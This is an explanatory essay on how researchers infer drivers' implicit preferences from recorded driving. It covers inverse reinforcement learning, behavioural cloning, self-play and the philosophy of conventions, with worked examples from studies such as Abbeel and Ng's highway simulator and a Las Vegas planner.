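# Inferring Implicit Human Preferences from Observed Driving

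## What it means to learn preferences from driving

Learning preferences from driving means working out what people care about on the road by studying recordings of how they drive. The recordings come from cameras above highways or from sensors on test cars, and the drivers in them never state what they want. Engineers use the results to build self-driving cars and to predict what human drivers will do next. The same problem interests researchers who hope AI systems could learn human values in general by watching what people do.

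On an ordinary drive to work, a woman brakes when a child steps off the kerb and takes the bends gently enough that her coffee doesn't spill. She keeps to one side of the road the whole way, stops at a stop sign although nobody else is around, and slows on the highway to let a van merge in front of her. Then she arrives at work. An observer could list at least six preferences from this drive: not hitting people, arriving, comfort, keeping to one side, stopping at signs, and letting others merge.

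People in nearly every human group prefer to avoid collisions, but which side of the road a driver keeps to depends on the country she grew up in. One might therefore guess that a machine learning from her driving would pick up the shared preferences and fail on the rules that hold only by social convention. Sarma and Hay (2016) make a related proposal about AI values in *Mammalian Value Systems*. They divide what people call human values into a part common to mammals, a part due to human cognition, and a part added by several millennia of social and cultural history. They suggest that a machine should start from the mammalian part and refine its picture by observation. Their argument rests on neuroscience and animal behaviour, but traffic is a good place to check the idea because a single commute contains both shared and conventional preferences.

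The claim runs two questions together. Does the learner recover the *reason* for the behaviour? And does it reproduce the *behaviour*?

Reproducing a driver's behaviour is different from learning the reasons for it. *An alternative to the Lewisian view of conventions* (Smit, 2016) describes a man who drives on the left and believes he does so out of religious conviction. In fact, he would switch to the right if keeping left stopped protecting him from head-on collisions. On video, his driving looks exactly like his neighbours'. A machine that copied him would reproduce his behaviour without capturing his reason for it. A machine that inferred he values the left side for its own sake would also predict his driving correctly, until he drove in a country that keeps right. Conversely, a machine could correctly infer that he wants to avoid collisions and still end up on the wrong side of the road.

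A car maker may be satisfied with a model of how people drive, but anyone who wants to learn human values from what people do also needs to know why they do it. No experiment seems to have tested both questions on both kinds of preference, so the evidence has to come from studies that each cover part of this.

### Demonstrations, policies, rewards and features

A *demonstration* is a recording of what a person did in each situation, for use as training data. In its simplest form, it is a list of pairs, each giving the positions of the cars and what the driver did. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The woman has one in her head, and a self-driving car has one in its software. A *reward function* scores situations or actions, and researchers model the driver as someone who tries to maximize the total score.

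Scoring every possible traffic situation separately would be hopeless, so researchers usually describe situations by *features*: measured properties such as the lane, the speed, or the distance to the next car. In the common form that Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* is a weighted sum of features:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

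Each φ is a feature and each w is the weight that the driver attaches to it. The weights are the preferences.

The woman is driving at 25 metres per second when the van's driver wants to merge, and she has three options for the next three seconds. This example assumes that only three features matter: progress (0.1 points per metre), hard braking (minus 2 points), and contact with another vehicle (minus 100 points). The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way with real ones.

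| Action | Progress | Chance of contact | Hard braking | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 75 m | 5% | no | 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 |
| Ease off | 70 m | 1% | no | 7 − 1 = 6 |
| Brake hard | 55 m | 0% | yes | 5.5 − 2 = 3.5 |

Easing off scores highest, so she eases off. An observer who sees this and knows the other two weights can work backwards to estimate her penalty for contact. Easing off scores better than holding speed when the penalty is above 12.5 points, and better than hard braking when it is below 350, so this one observation shows only that the penalty is between 12.5 and 350. Observations at other gaps and speeds would narrow the range.

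They would not help with a feature that is missing from the list. Perhaps the woman saw little danger in the van and eased off to be kind. Without a feature for kindness, the observer will attribute her slowing entirely to fear of a crash. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) reports such a test on recorded lane changes from a Californian highway. The researchers fitted the drivers' preferences with and without a feature for courtesy, and the version with courtesy reproduced the human driving better. The features are chosen before any learning, usually by a person.

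### Three ways to get a driving policy

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) works backwards from demonstrations to infer a reward function. The learner starts with the demonstrations, a model of how traffic responds to each action, an assumption about the driver, and usually a list of features. The classic version assumes that the driver chooses optimally according to her own preferences. The learner must then find the reward function that best explains what she did. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car joining a congested freeway, where recordings of earlier drivers on the same kind of ramp could show how a typical driver trades safety against speed.

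Researchers infer the reward from driving because writing it by hand is harder than it looks. Arora and Doshi try a simple rule for the merge, plus 1 for an action that brings the two cars' speeds closer and minus 1 for one that widens the gap in speed, but note that it omits keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind. Fixing each omission takes another term and more tuning. They also repeat the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a reward function transfers to new settings better than a policy does, because a small change in the surroundings can make a learned policy useless even though the preferences behind it still apply.

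IRL is the only one of the three methods here that tries to infer the reasons for a driver's behaviour, but it can return a wrong reason that fits the data perfectly. As the survey recounts, Andrew Ng and Russell noticed early on that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that scores everything zero, which fits because it makes every action equally good.

*Behavioural cloning* takes the demonstrations as given and trains a policy to produce the same action as the person in the same situation, without modelling the person's reasons. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) describes a well-known case in which Bojarski and colleagues used about a hundred hours of human driving to train a policy that turned images from a front-facing camera into steering commands. No part of such a system represents the driver's desire to arrive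 or to avoid a crash. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) contrasts cloning with IRL on this point, describing cloning as mimicking the expert without any reasoning about motives.

Cloning is limited by the range of situations in the recordings, and good drivers rarely get into trouble. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of one driving model as the car ahead slows to a stop. The cloned version had never learned to slow down and steer clear, because the critical moments before a stop were too rare in its training data. Yet every second of such recordings shows which side of the road people use. If the goal is only to reproduce behaviour, a pure convention may be the easiest thing for a cloned policy to learn, while avoiding a collision may be one of the harder ones, even though drivers share that preference.

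The other version of that model did slow down and go round the stopped car. Its developers had trained it by *self-play*, which is trial and error among copies of itself. Pure self-play uses no human demonstrations. The engineers supply a simulator and a reward function, and the learner must find a policy that scores well when all the other cars are running the same policy. As the copies improve, so does the traffic each one drives in. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses a very short reward: plus 1 for reaching the destination, minus 1 for hitting something or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

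Other teams write longer reward functions. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares a simple reward, which covers only the goal, collisions and leaving the road, with one that adds terms for comfort and lane alignment. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe a policy they want to run on a real car in Tartu. Their simulated drivers gain points for reaching waypoints, staying near the lane centre, pointing along the road and keeping moving. They lose points for hitting vehicles or the road edge, running red lights and accelerating harshly. The team draws most of the weights on these terms at random for each driver. The penalty for hitting another vehicle ranges from zero to a set maximum, so some drivers avoid collisions above all else and others have little incentive to avoid them.

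A self-play policy that avoids collisions has therefore not learned that preference from anyone. An engineer specified it, and in the Tartu simulator the team can set it to zero. Training teaches the policy how to act on it. Pure self-play also provides no information about driving conventions unless someone specifies those too. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that a policy rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to get there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. This supports the claim that self-play misses conventions, but not the claim that it learns shared preferences, because the preference for safety was specified before training began.

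### Lewis on convention

The standard account of what a convention is comes from the philosopher David Lewis, in his book *Convention* (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) takes driving on the right in the United States as its opening example. For Lewis, a regularity in how the members of a group behave in some recurring situation is a convention when five things hold, and when it is common knowledge in the group that they hold:

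1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that all should conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. There is an incompatible alternative about which everyone would feel the same way, if at least all but one followed that instead.

Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A convention is arbitrary, meaning that some alternative to it would do as well. Eating is a regularity, but it has no such alternative, so it is not a convention.

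In one example game, two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each must keep to their own left or right. If both make the same choice, they pass safely and get 1 point each. If they choose differently, they crash and get -10 points each.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **A keeps right** | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A and B both keep left. If either switches alone, that driver drops from 1 to minus 10, a loss of 11 points, so neither has a reason to switch. The same is true if both keep right. Both matched outcomes are therefore *Nash equilibria*, outcomes from which nobody can gain by switching alone. Lewis requires something stronger, that nobody would gain if *anybody* switched alone. The game meets this condition too, because A also loses 11 points if B switches.

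Keeping left remains stable even if some drivers are careless. Let *p* be the share of oncoming drivers who keep left. Keeping left then averages 11*p* − 10 points and keeping right averages 1 − 11*p*, so keeping left is better whenever *p* is above one half. If 99 in 100 drivers keep left, a driver who also keeps left averages 0.89 points, while one who keeps right averages −9.89.

The payoffs don't show which side of the road people drive on in a particular country. Swapping "left" and "right" throughout the table leaves it unchanged, so a method that looked only at the payoffs would have no more reason to answer "left" than "right". A learner can know exactly how much people hate crashing and still have only even odds of picking the correct side in Britain. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) used self-play in a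 small traffic game and found that different training runs produced different conventions, with both appearing across the runs.

The payoffs don't specify which side of the road to drive on, but one look at a British street would show that people there drive on the left. Whether a learner picks the correct side therefore depends mostly on whether it can observe any human driving.

Observing how people drive does not settle why they drive that way. British recordings fit a reward function that rewards keeping left and one that rewards passing oncoming cars safely equally well. Both functions lead to the same driving as long as everybody keeps left, but to different driving when somebody doesn't. Smit describes a driver in Britain who meets a car on the wrong side and has to break the rule to avoid it. A driver who swerves right in this case shows that the purpose of keeping left was to pass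 oncoming cars safely. Such moments are rare on the road, and so presumably in the recordings.

Philosophers have objected to nearly every clause of Lewis's definition, and some of the objections matter for traffic. Margaret Gilbert argued that a group can have a convention of sending thank-you notes even if few of its members still do so. Lewis's strict definition rules that out, though he later allowed for exceptions. Stopping completely at an empty junction may be a convention in Gilbert's sense. Others, including Cailin O'Connor, hold that being conventional is a matter of degree and that almost everything is at least a little conventional. If they are right, the claim that learners succeed on shared preferences and fail on conventions can't rest on a sharp distinction between the two, though which side of the road to drive on is still a nearly pure convention.

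### Four kinds of driving rule

Separating four kinds of rule helps to sort the evidence. The difference between the first two is close to the one psychologists draw between moral and conventional rules.

**Harm avoidance** covers not hitting pedestrians, not running into the car ahead, and braking in time. The reason for these behaviors is that nearly everyone wants to prevent injuries, and it holds regardless of what other drivers do.

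**Pure coordination** covers the side of the road. Nobody need care which option wins, provided that everyone picks the same one.

**Informal local norms** cover how small a gap a driver may take, who yields when the road narrows, and whether to let a van in. *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "driving culture" for these shared habits, which go beyond traffic regulations and vary between countries, regions and even cities. Unlike the convention of which side of the road to drive on, these norms usually leave one driver worse off than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game with the same structure, in which a phone call drops and each person would rather the other rang back. The caller gets 1 point and the one who waits gets 2, but both get nothing if both call or both wait. Merging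 similarly has two stable outcomes, one with each driver going first, and the drivers disagree about which is better. A recording of a driver giving way could therefore reflect local custom, personal generosity or fear of damaging the car.

Drivers often exceed the speed limit or fail to stop fully at stop signs, and the gap between the law and what people do can be a local norm. *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (2018) describes a hypothetical self-driving car arriving in a place where people always drive at least 20 miles an hour over the limit on the highway, or always 5 under. Where everyone speeds, a policy must either break the law by copying local drivers or fit in badly by obeying it.

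Many rules belong to more than one kind. Keeping right is a pure coordination rule, but the law also enforces it, and breaking it can kill people. A red light is a coordinating signal that could have been blue, but the law also requires drivers to stop at it, and stopping prevents collisions.

The stop sign may be the best example of the overlap, because Sisask and colleagues accidentally separated its safety purpose from its legal requirement. Their map of Tartu did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so they treated them all as yield signs, which are much more common there, and set no penalty for driving through. They then tested the policy in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator that does count stop-sign violations, and watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62% there was no other vehicle at the junction, or none that the car had to respond to. In another 24% the car stopped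 to give way, but before or after the place the sign required. In the remaining 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Although CARLA counted all of these as violations, the policy had mostly learned the part of the rule that prevents crashes, even with no reward for stopping, and ignored the part that exists only because the law requires it.

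## Recovering a driver's priorities on a simulated highway

The Tartu engineers wrote their simulated drivers' reward function by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried instead to infer one from two minutes of driving. They wrote that they could drive competently but couldn't confidently say how much weight to give a safe following distance relative to a reasonable speed or a slight preference for the middle lane. The true reward is easy to name in English (they suggest "personal happiness"), but nobody knows how to compute it from the positions of cars.

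Abbeel and Ng's reward function is again a weighted sum of features, but it scores situations rather than actions. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. They assume that the driver tries to maximize this reward but may not succeed.

### Matching the driver's totals

The method relies on a quantity called *feature expectations*. These are the totals of each feature that a driver following a given policy can expect to accumulate, with later moments counting for less:

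μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

Here π is the policy, φ(s₀) lists the values of all the features at the first moment, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. E is an average over many drives, since the traffic differs each time. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a drive has three moments, two in the right lane and then one in the left. The total is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for the right lane and 0.81 for the left. If the driver's weights are 0.5 for the right lane and −0.1 for the left, the drive is worth 0.95 − 0.081 = 0.869 points.

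A policy's expected score is therefore the weights multiplied by its feature expectations, so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected score whatever the weights are. A learner that matches the driver's feature expectations will do as well as the driver under the driver's own weights, even if it never identifies them.

To match them, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates between guessing weights and finding the best policy for the guess:

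1. Estimate the driver's feature expectations from the recordings. Pick any policy to start with and compute its feature expectations too.
2. Find the weights under which the driver outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below a chosen tolerance, ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning (training to maximize a given reward) to find the best policy for those weights.
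5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations and go back to step 2.

The result is a collection of policies. A person can test them and pick a good one, or the software can blend them by choosing one at random at the start of each drive.

The paper also gives a simpler version, which sets the new weights to the driver's feature expectations minus those of a blend of the policies found so far. In an invented example with two features, both measured as shares of time, the driver never touches another car and spends 60% of the time in the right lane. The starting policy is in contact with other cars 10% of the time and in the right lane 33% of the time, so the first weights are −0.10 for contact and +0.27 for the right lane. The best policy for those weights is in contact 2% of the time and in the right lane 90% of the time. A roughly even blend of the two policies is in the right lane 61%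 of the time, close to the driver's 60%, but is still in contact 6% of the time. The next weights are therefore −0.06 for contact and −0.01 for the right lane.

The weight on the right lane has gone from clearly positive to slightly negative, although the driver's behaviour has not changed. Each round's weights correct whatever the learner is still getting wrong, so they need not be a good estimate of what the driver wants.

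### Five drivers, two of them trying to crash

Abbeel and Ng built a highway simulator in which the car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It can steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side, and because it can't brake, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a crash. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, which gave 1,200 samples per style. The learner had 15 features. Five recorded which lane or roadside the car was in, and ten recorded the distance to the closest car in the same lane, where a distance of zero meant a collision.

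The "nice" driver put avoiding collisions first, then preferred the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to going off-road. The "nasty" driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. A third driver kept to the right lane but went off-road to avoid cars there. A fourth drove off-road on the right and returned to the road to hit cars in the right lane. The fifth stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars.

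The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style, and the researchers then chose a policy by inspection. The paper prints results for six of the 15 features. These are the ones for collisions and the right lane, with the time shares converted to percentages:

| Style | Time in collision: driver / learner | Weight on collision | Time in right lane: driver / learner | Weight on right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
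| Nice | 0% / 0.01% | −0.077 | 59.8% / 60.4% | +0.032 |
| Nasty | 11.7% / 13.3% | +0.234 | 47.0% / 57.6% | +0.058 |
| Right lane, nice | 0% / 0% | −0.106 | 70.6% / 74.5% | +0.093 |
| Right lane, nasty | 6.0% / 5.7% | +0.108 | 29.1% / 26.7% | +0.059 |
| Middle lane | 6.0% / 5.4% | +0.009 | 0% / 0% | −0.510 |

The learner learned a preference for collisions as readily as an aversion to them. The policy trained on the nasty driver even spent slightly more time hitting cars than the driver did. The method also distinguished between the drivers in the last two rows, who both spent 6% of their time in collisions. It inferred a large collision weight for the driver who hit cars on purpose and a weight close to zero for the one who was indifferent to collisions.

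The test was small, and the demonstrators were acting out styles they had invented. With no true reward to check against, Abbeel and Ng could claim only that the algorithm mimicked each style "qualitatively". But the test does show that the method doesn't favour preferences that nearly everyone shares. It would presumably find an aversion to collisions in ordinary traffic because ordinary drivers have one.

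Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), saw it as a drawback that Abbeel and Ng's learner is guaranteed to perform almost the same as its teacher, even when the teacher is bad. They built a similar simulator with three features (collisions, leaving the road, and speed) and a "bad" driver who went slowly and tried to hit things. This driver had 2.23 collisions per second, and so did the policy that Abbeel and Ng's method produced.

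Syed and Schapire's own method treats learning as a game against an opponent who chooses the weights. The opponent picks the weights under which the learner does worst relative to the driver, and the learner looks for the policy that does best against such an opponent. The designers declare in advance whether each feature is good or bad, and the opponent's weights must be consistent with that. When trained on the same bad driver, this method produced a policy that drove at medium speed and never crashed.

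The learner did equally well with no driver to observe. It avoided collisions because the designers had specified that collisions are bad. Syed and Schapire advise designers who are unsure about a feature to include both the feature and its negative, but doing this for every feature makes the learner go back to imitating the driver. Their approach resembles Sarma and Hay's suggestion that a machine should start from the preferences mammals share. It seems a sensible way to build a car, but it does not support the idea that a learner discovers those preferences by watching people drive.

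Prior knowledge also didn't always make the learner safe. A second driver always went at top speed, didn't care about crashing, and had 1.1 collisions per second. Syed and Schapire's learner reduced this only to 0.5. It couldn't slow down because it had to do at least as well as the driver under every permitted set of weights, including one that counts only speed.

### A good copy with the wrong weights

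Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers performance. If the learner's feature expectations are within ε of the driver's, then for any weights of the permitted size,

|w·μ(learner) − w·μ(driver)| ≤ ε

For the nice driver, the largest mismatch among the six printed features is in the left lane, where the driver spent 13.3% of the time and the learner 9.0%. Their average scores per moment therefore differ by at most about 0.04 points on a scale from −1 to 1, whatever the driver's true weights on those six features. The learner matched the nasty driver less closely, with the largest mismatch, 14.7 percentage points, in the middle lane.

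The number of recordings needed depends on the number of features and not on the number of possible traffic situations. For *k* features and a failure probability of δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

With 15 features, a 5% chance of failure and an allowed loss of 0.1 points per moment, the formula gives about 19,000 recordings. The experiment used one per driving style. Far fewer than 19,000 may be enough, since the formula covers the worst case, but the theorem doesn't explain why two minutes of driving was sufficient.

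Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that there is no such guarantee for the weights, though they add that the weights they found generally make intuitive sense. Some of the weights are not intuitive, however. The nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left, but the inferred weights are nearly equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. This driver left the road only on the right, probably because the car was usually in the right lane. The inferred penalty for going off-road is about twelve times as large on the left as on the right, although the driver's stated ranking made no distinction between them. For the driver who never left the middle lane, the weights are −0.51 for the right lane and −0.28 for the left, and the description of that style does not explain the difference.

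This doesn't matter to someone who wants a car that drives like the nice driver on the same highway, but it would matter if roadworks closed the right lane. By the stated ranking, the driver would move to the middle, whereas a policy trained on the inferred weights would gain almost nothing by choosing the middle over the left. Knowing what the driver values requires weights that still hold when the road changes, and matching totals on the old road doesn't provide them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still calls the problem ill-posed, for the reason Ng and Russell noticed early on.

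### The features come from the designers

The learner could find a preference for the right lane only because Abbeel and Ng had given it lane features. If they had left those out and kept the ten distance features, a policy that drove in the left lane and swerved off the road on the left could have matched the totals of the driver who kept right, provided that traffic was similar in both lanes. The algorithm would then have stopped with a policy that kept the car on the wrong side of the highway.

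The same goes for collisions. Had the designers supplied only lane features, the learner would have had no way to represent a wish to avoid other cars, or to hit them. So this experiment gives no reason to expect a learner to succeed on shared preferences and fail on conventions. It can learn either kind if the right feature is on the list. (All the simulated traffic runs in the same direction, so the lane preference here is more like a custom of keeping right on a highway than the choice between driving on the left and on the right.)

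A missing feature does more harm the more the driver cares about it. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest part of the true reward that the features fail to capture. If the driver cares a great deal about a feature that was left out, very little of the guarantee may remain. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) studies a learner that sees only some of the features its teacher cares about. It finds that demonstrations alone cannot, in general, give such a learner a reasonable guarantee on the true reward. The teacher may have to point out the missing feature.

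### Can software build the features?

Abbeel and Ng called for methods that would construct features automatically. One influential approach starts with a long list of simple components and has the software combine them. For example, a driver might like to go fast but slow down near police cars. A weighted sum with one feature for speed and another for nearby police can't represent this preference, because going faster adds the same number of points whether or not police are there. Representing it requires a combined feature that is on only when the car is both going fast and close to police.

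Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built such combinations automatically. They tested their method, FIRL, on a simulated highway with a "lawful" driver, who does not speed in the right lane, and an "outlaw", who speeds except near police. On a new stretch of road, FIRL mispredicted 22.9% of the lawful driver's actions, compared with 38.6% for Abbeel and Ng's method and 42.7% for random choice. Abbeel and Ng's learner also drove at close to the lowest speed. It had done well in 2004 with 15 features chosen by people who knew which ones mattered, but here many of the features were irrelevant. Levine and colleagues attribute a related method's similar failure to irrelevant features, which it had no way to discard.

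Levine, Koltun and Popović, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), report that FIRL failed to capture the relationship between speed and police cars when it learned from human demonstrations. Their newer method, which allows the reward to be a nonlinear function of the features, did capture it. Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same weakness in FIRL with a simulated driver who avoided high speeds near police. FIRL inferred a reward very different from the true one, while Choi and Kim's method and the 2011 method came close.

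These learners recovered a rule about police, which is a preference specific to humans, but they had help from the features they were given. Choi and Kim's list of 31 components included the distance to the nearest police car and to the nearest police motorcycle. They call it a "small assumption" that an expert supplies every component that might matter, and it may be small for a highway with four kinds of vehicle. Dragan and colleagues (2022) would presumably disagree about real driving, since they consider it impossible to specify all the relevant features of a real-world task in advance. They argue that learning directly from raw data is hard too, because the robot has to work out at the same time which features matter and how to combine them. They propose that people teach the robot individual features first.

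*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) presents a method that needs no list of relevant components. It builds candidate features from mathematical functions of the recorded variables and keeps a small number of them. This removes much of the designers' work, but they still decide what to record. If a recording contains only the positions and speeds of cars, no combination of those variables will reliably distinguish a police car from a taxi.

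## Inferring objectives from recorded traffic

Ordinary traffic is messier than the invented driving styles in Abbeel and Ng's simulator. A driver who signals before nine lane changes may forget before the tenth, even though the road is the same. If a learner assumes that the driver always picks her best option, only a weight of zero on signalling fits both choices, because signalling and not signalling are then equally good. The learner would wrongly conclude that someone who signals 90% of the time doesn't care about signalling.

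### Maximum-entropy IRL

A popular way round this problem is *maximum-entropy IRL*, which assumes that drivers usually choose better options but not always. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the probability of a trajectory (the path a car takes over some stretch of time) proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ exp(R(τ′))

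Here τ is the trajectory the driver took, R is its total reward, and the sum runs over every trajectory τ′ she could have taken. Each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

For the woman who met a merging van, holding her speed scored 2.5 points, easing off scored 6 and braking hard scored 3.5. Under this model she eases off 90% of the time, brakes hard 7% of the time and holds her speed 3% of the time. If all her scores were twice as large, she would ease off 99% of the time. The size of the weights therefore reflects both how much she cares and how reliably she acts on it, and the model can't separate the two.

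The name comes from how Ziebart and colleagues derive the formula. Like Abbeel and Ng, they require the learner to match the driver's feature totals. Many mixtures of trajectories have the same totals, and Abbeel and Ng had no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues choose the mixture with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one, which adds no assumptions beyond the totals. That mixture always has the exponential form above.

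Fitting the weights is then simple in principle. The learner compares the total of each feature in the recordings with the total that the current weights predict. It raises the weight on signalling if drivers signalled more often than predicted and lowers it if they signalled less often. It stops when the totals agree.

Ziebart and colleagues applied this to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from Yellow Cab taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each piece of road by features such as its type and number of lanes, and inferred how much the drivers disliked each feature. The resulting model could recommend routes that used some of the drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic. The inferred preferences are real, but they concern which streets to take. These road features can't show whether the drivers cared about crashes or about which side of the street they used.

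### From how often to how much

The simplest use of the formula is a rule that a driver either follows or breaks. Suppose that following it earns *w* points and breaking it earns nothing. The probability of following it is then

p = exp(w) / (exp(w) + 1), which rearranges to w = ln(p / (1 − p))

So the learner can calculate each rule's weight directly from the rate of compliance. The table below uses invented rates and assumes 1,000 chances to break each rule. The last column adds a prior, which is explained later.

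| Rule | Times followed | Fitted weight | Weight with a prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal before changing lanes | 900 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Stop fully at a stop sign | 200 | −1.39 | −1.38 |
| Don't hit anything | 1,000 | no upper limit | 6.91 |
| Keep to the right-hand side | 1,000 | no upper limit | 6.91 |

Signalling gets a sensible positive weight. The stop sign gets a weight of −1.39, which implies that these drivers dislike stopping at stop signs. But a driver who values obeying the sign and dislikes the delay even more would produce the same weight. If obeying the sign adds 1.61 points and the delay subtracts 3, the sum is −1.39. To separate the effect of the sign from that of the delay, the learner needs a feature for delay and recordings of places where drivers lose time by stopping but no sign requires them to stop.

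The last two rows matter most for the claim about shared preferences and conventions. At a weight of 5, the model predicts that drivers will avoid a collision in about 993 of 1,000 chances. At 10, it predicts slightly under 1,000. In the recordings, drivers avoided a collision all 1,000 times, so a larger weight always fits slightly better and the weight keeps growing. The same is true of keeping right. The learner can't distinguish the two from the recordings, even though avoiding collisions is a preference that nearly everyone holds and keeping right is a convention that half the world could reverse without loss.

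A *prior* is an initial assumption about the weights, which the learner then adjusts to fit the data. It removes the infinite weights but doesn't solve this problem. One simple prior treats each rule as if the learner had already seen it followed once and broken once. A rule with no recorded breaches then gets a weight of ln(1,001/1), or 6.91, whether it concerns avoiding collisions or keeping to the right. Ten times as many recordings would raise both weights to 9.21, so past a certain point the weight mostly depends on how much data the learner has seen.

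A designer could choose a different prior for each rule, for example by assuming that people care strongly about collisions and only weakly about sides of the road. The weights would then be different, but the difference would come from the designer, as the aversion to crashes did in Syed and Schapire's learner.

### Two tests that separate a convention from a shared preference

Two kinds of data would distinguish the last two rows without the designer's help.

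One is a population that follows the opposite convention. If we add 1,000 chances from Britain, where everybody keeps left and nobody (in this example) crashes, drivers keep right in 1,000 of the 2,000 chances, so the weight on keeping right falls to zero. They avoid collisions in all 2,000, so the weight on avoiding collisions rises to 7.60. The learner can also fit the two countries separately. The weight on keeping right then has opposite signs in the two countries, while the weight on avoiding collisions is the same in both.

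This works only if the feature is "keeps right". With a feature for "keeps to the side that is normal here", drivers in both countries comply every time and the convention looks universal again. The second feature describes a preference nearly everyone does seem to have, which is to drive on the same side as everybody else. But a learner with only this feature must still be told which side is normal in the country where it will drive.

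The other useful kind of data is the emergency that Smit describes, in which a driver has to break one rule to keep the other. A few such emergencies can separate two weights that any amount of ordinary driving leaves equal. Suppose that 20 drivers meet a car head-on in their own lane and can escape only by crossing the centre line. If the two weights were equal, about 10 of them would cross. If 19 cross, the weight on avoiding the collision must exceed the weight on keeping right by ln(19/1), or 2.94 points.

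Neither test is enough by itself, as a third preference shows. People everywhere presumably dislike being thrown forward by hard braking, but they brake hard to avoid a crash.

| Preference | In a country with the opposite convention | When it conflicts with avoiding a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Not hitting anything | unchanged | not applicable |
| Not braking hard | unchanged | drivers give it up |
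| Keeping right | reversed | drivers give it up |

If we looked only at emergencies, we would put comfort and keeping right in the same group. Comparing countries separates the two, but it doesn't show why people keep right. To learn that, we need to observe an emergency, as with Smit's driver who thinks he keeps left for religious reasons.

However, emergencies are rare, and a learner whose training data contains none has to rely on what its designers built in. The studies of real traffic below differ mainly in how much the designers built in.

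### Scoring trajectories on the Las Vegas Strip

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a planner called DriveIRL that the self-driving company Motional tested on public roads. It chooses what to do in three steps:

1. A hand-written generator proposes between about 50 and 150 trajectories. They range from hard braking to moderate acceleration, and all of them lead back to the planned route.
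2. A hand-written safety filter imagines that the car follows each trajectory for one second and then brakes firmly, while the vehicles around it brake hard. It discards any trajectory that would bring the car within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead.
3. A neural network with about 88,700 adjustable numbers scores the remaining trajectories, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

Only the third step involves learning from people. The team trained the network by maximum-entropy IRL on about 556 hours of skilled human driving in Las Vegas, cut into 182,032 scenes of 11 seconds. They removed scenes with lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to learn to follow other traffic. They also chose the network's six features: time to collision, the speed and distance of the vehicle ahead, abrupt changes in acceleration, sideways acceleration, continuity with the last second of driving,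 and closeness to the speed limit.

The network thus had to infer from human choices how much each of these matters in each situation. To measure each feature's contribution, the team removed one feature at a time, retrained the network and ran it in 1,000 recorded scenes. The last column of the table shows how far the car strayed from the human's path, and lower is better in every column.

| Version | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Distance from human driving |
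|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.001 | 0.015 | 2.29 |
| No time to collision | 0.055 | 0.070 | 2.68 |
| No information on the vehicle ahead | 0.004 | 0.035 | 2.83 |
| No speed limit | 0.002 | 0.028 | 2.48 |
| Unsafe examples left in training | 0.036 | 0.049 | 2.52 |

Without the time to collision as an input, the network's collision rate rose 55-fold, although the human driving was just as careful as before. The network still had the distance to the vehicle ahead, but that was a poor substitute. The lesson is the same as for the simulated highway, but here the drivers are real and practically all of them share the preference.

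The last row needs more explanation. The network can only choose among the generator's proposals, so the team discarded any that might be unsafe and trained the network to pick the remaining one closest to the human's actual path. When they skipped the safety filter, the collision rate rose to 0.036. So part of the car's caution came from the engineers' idea of safety, and copying the human as closely as possible would not have produced it.

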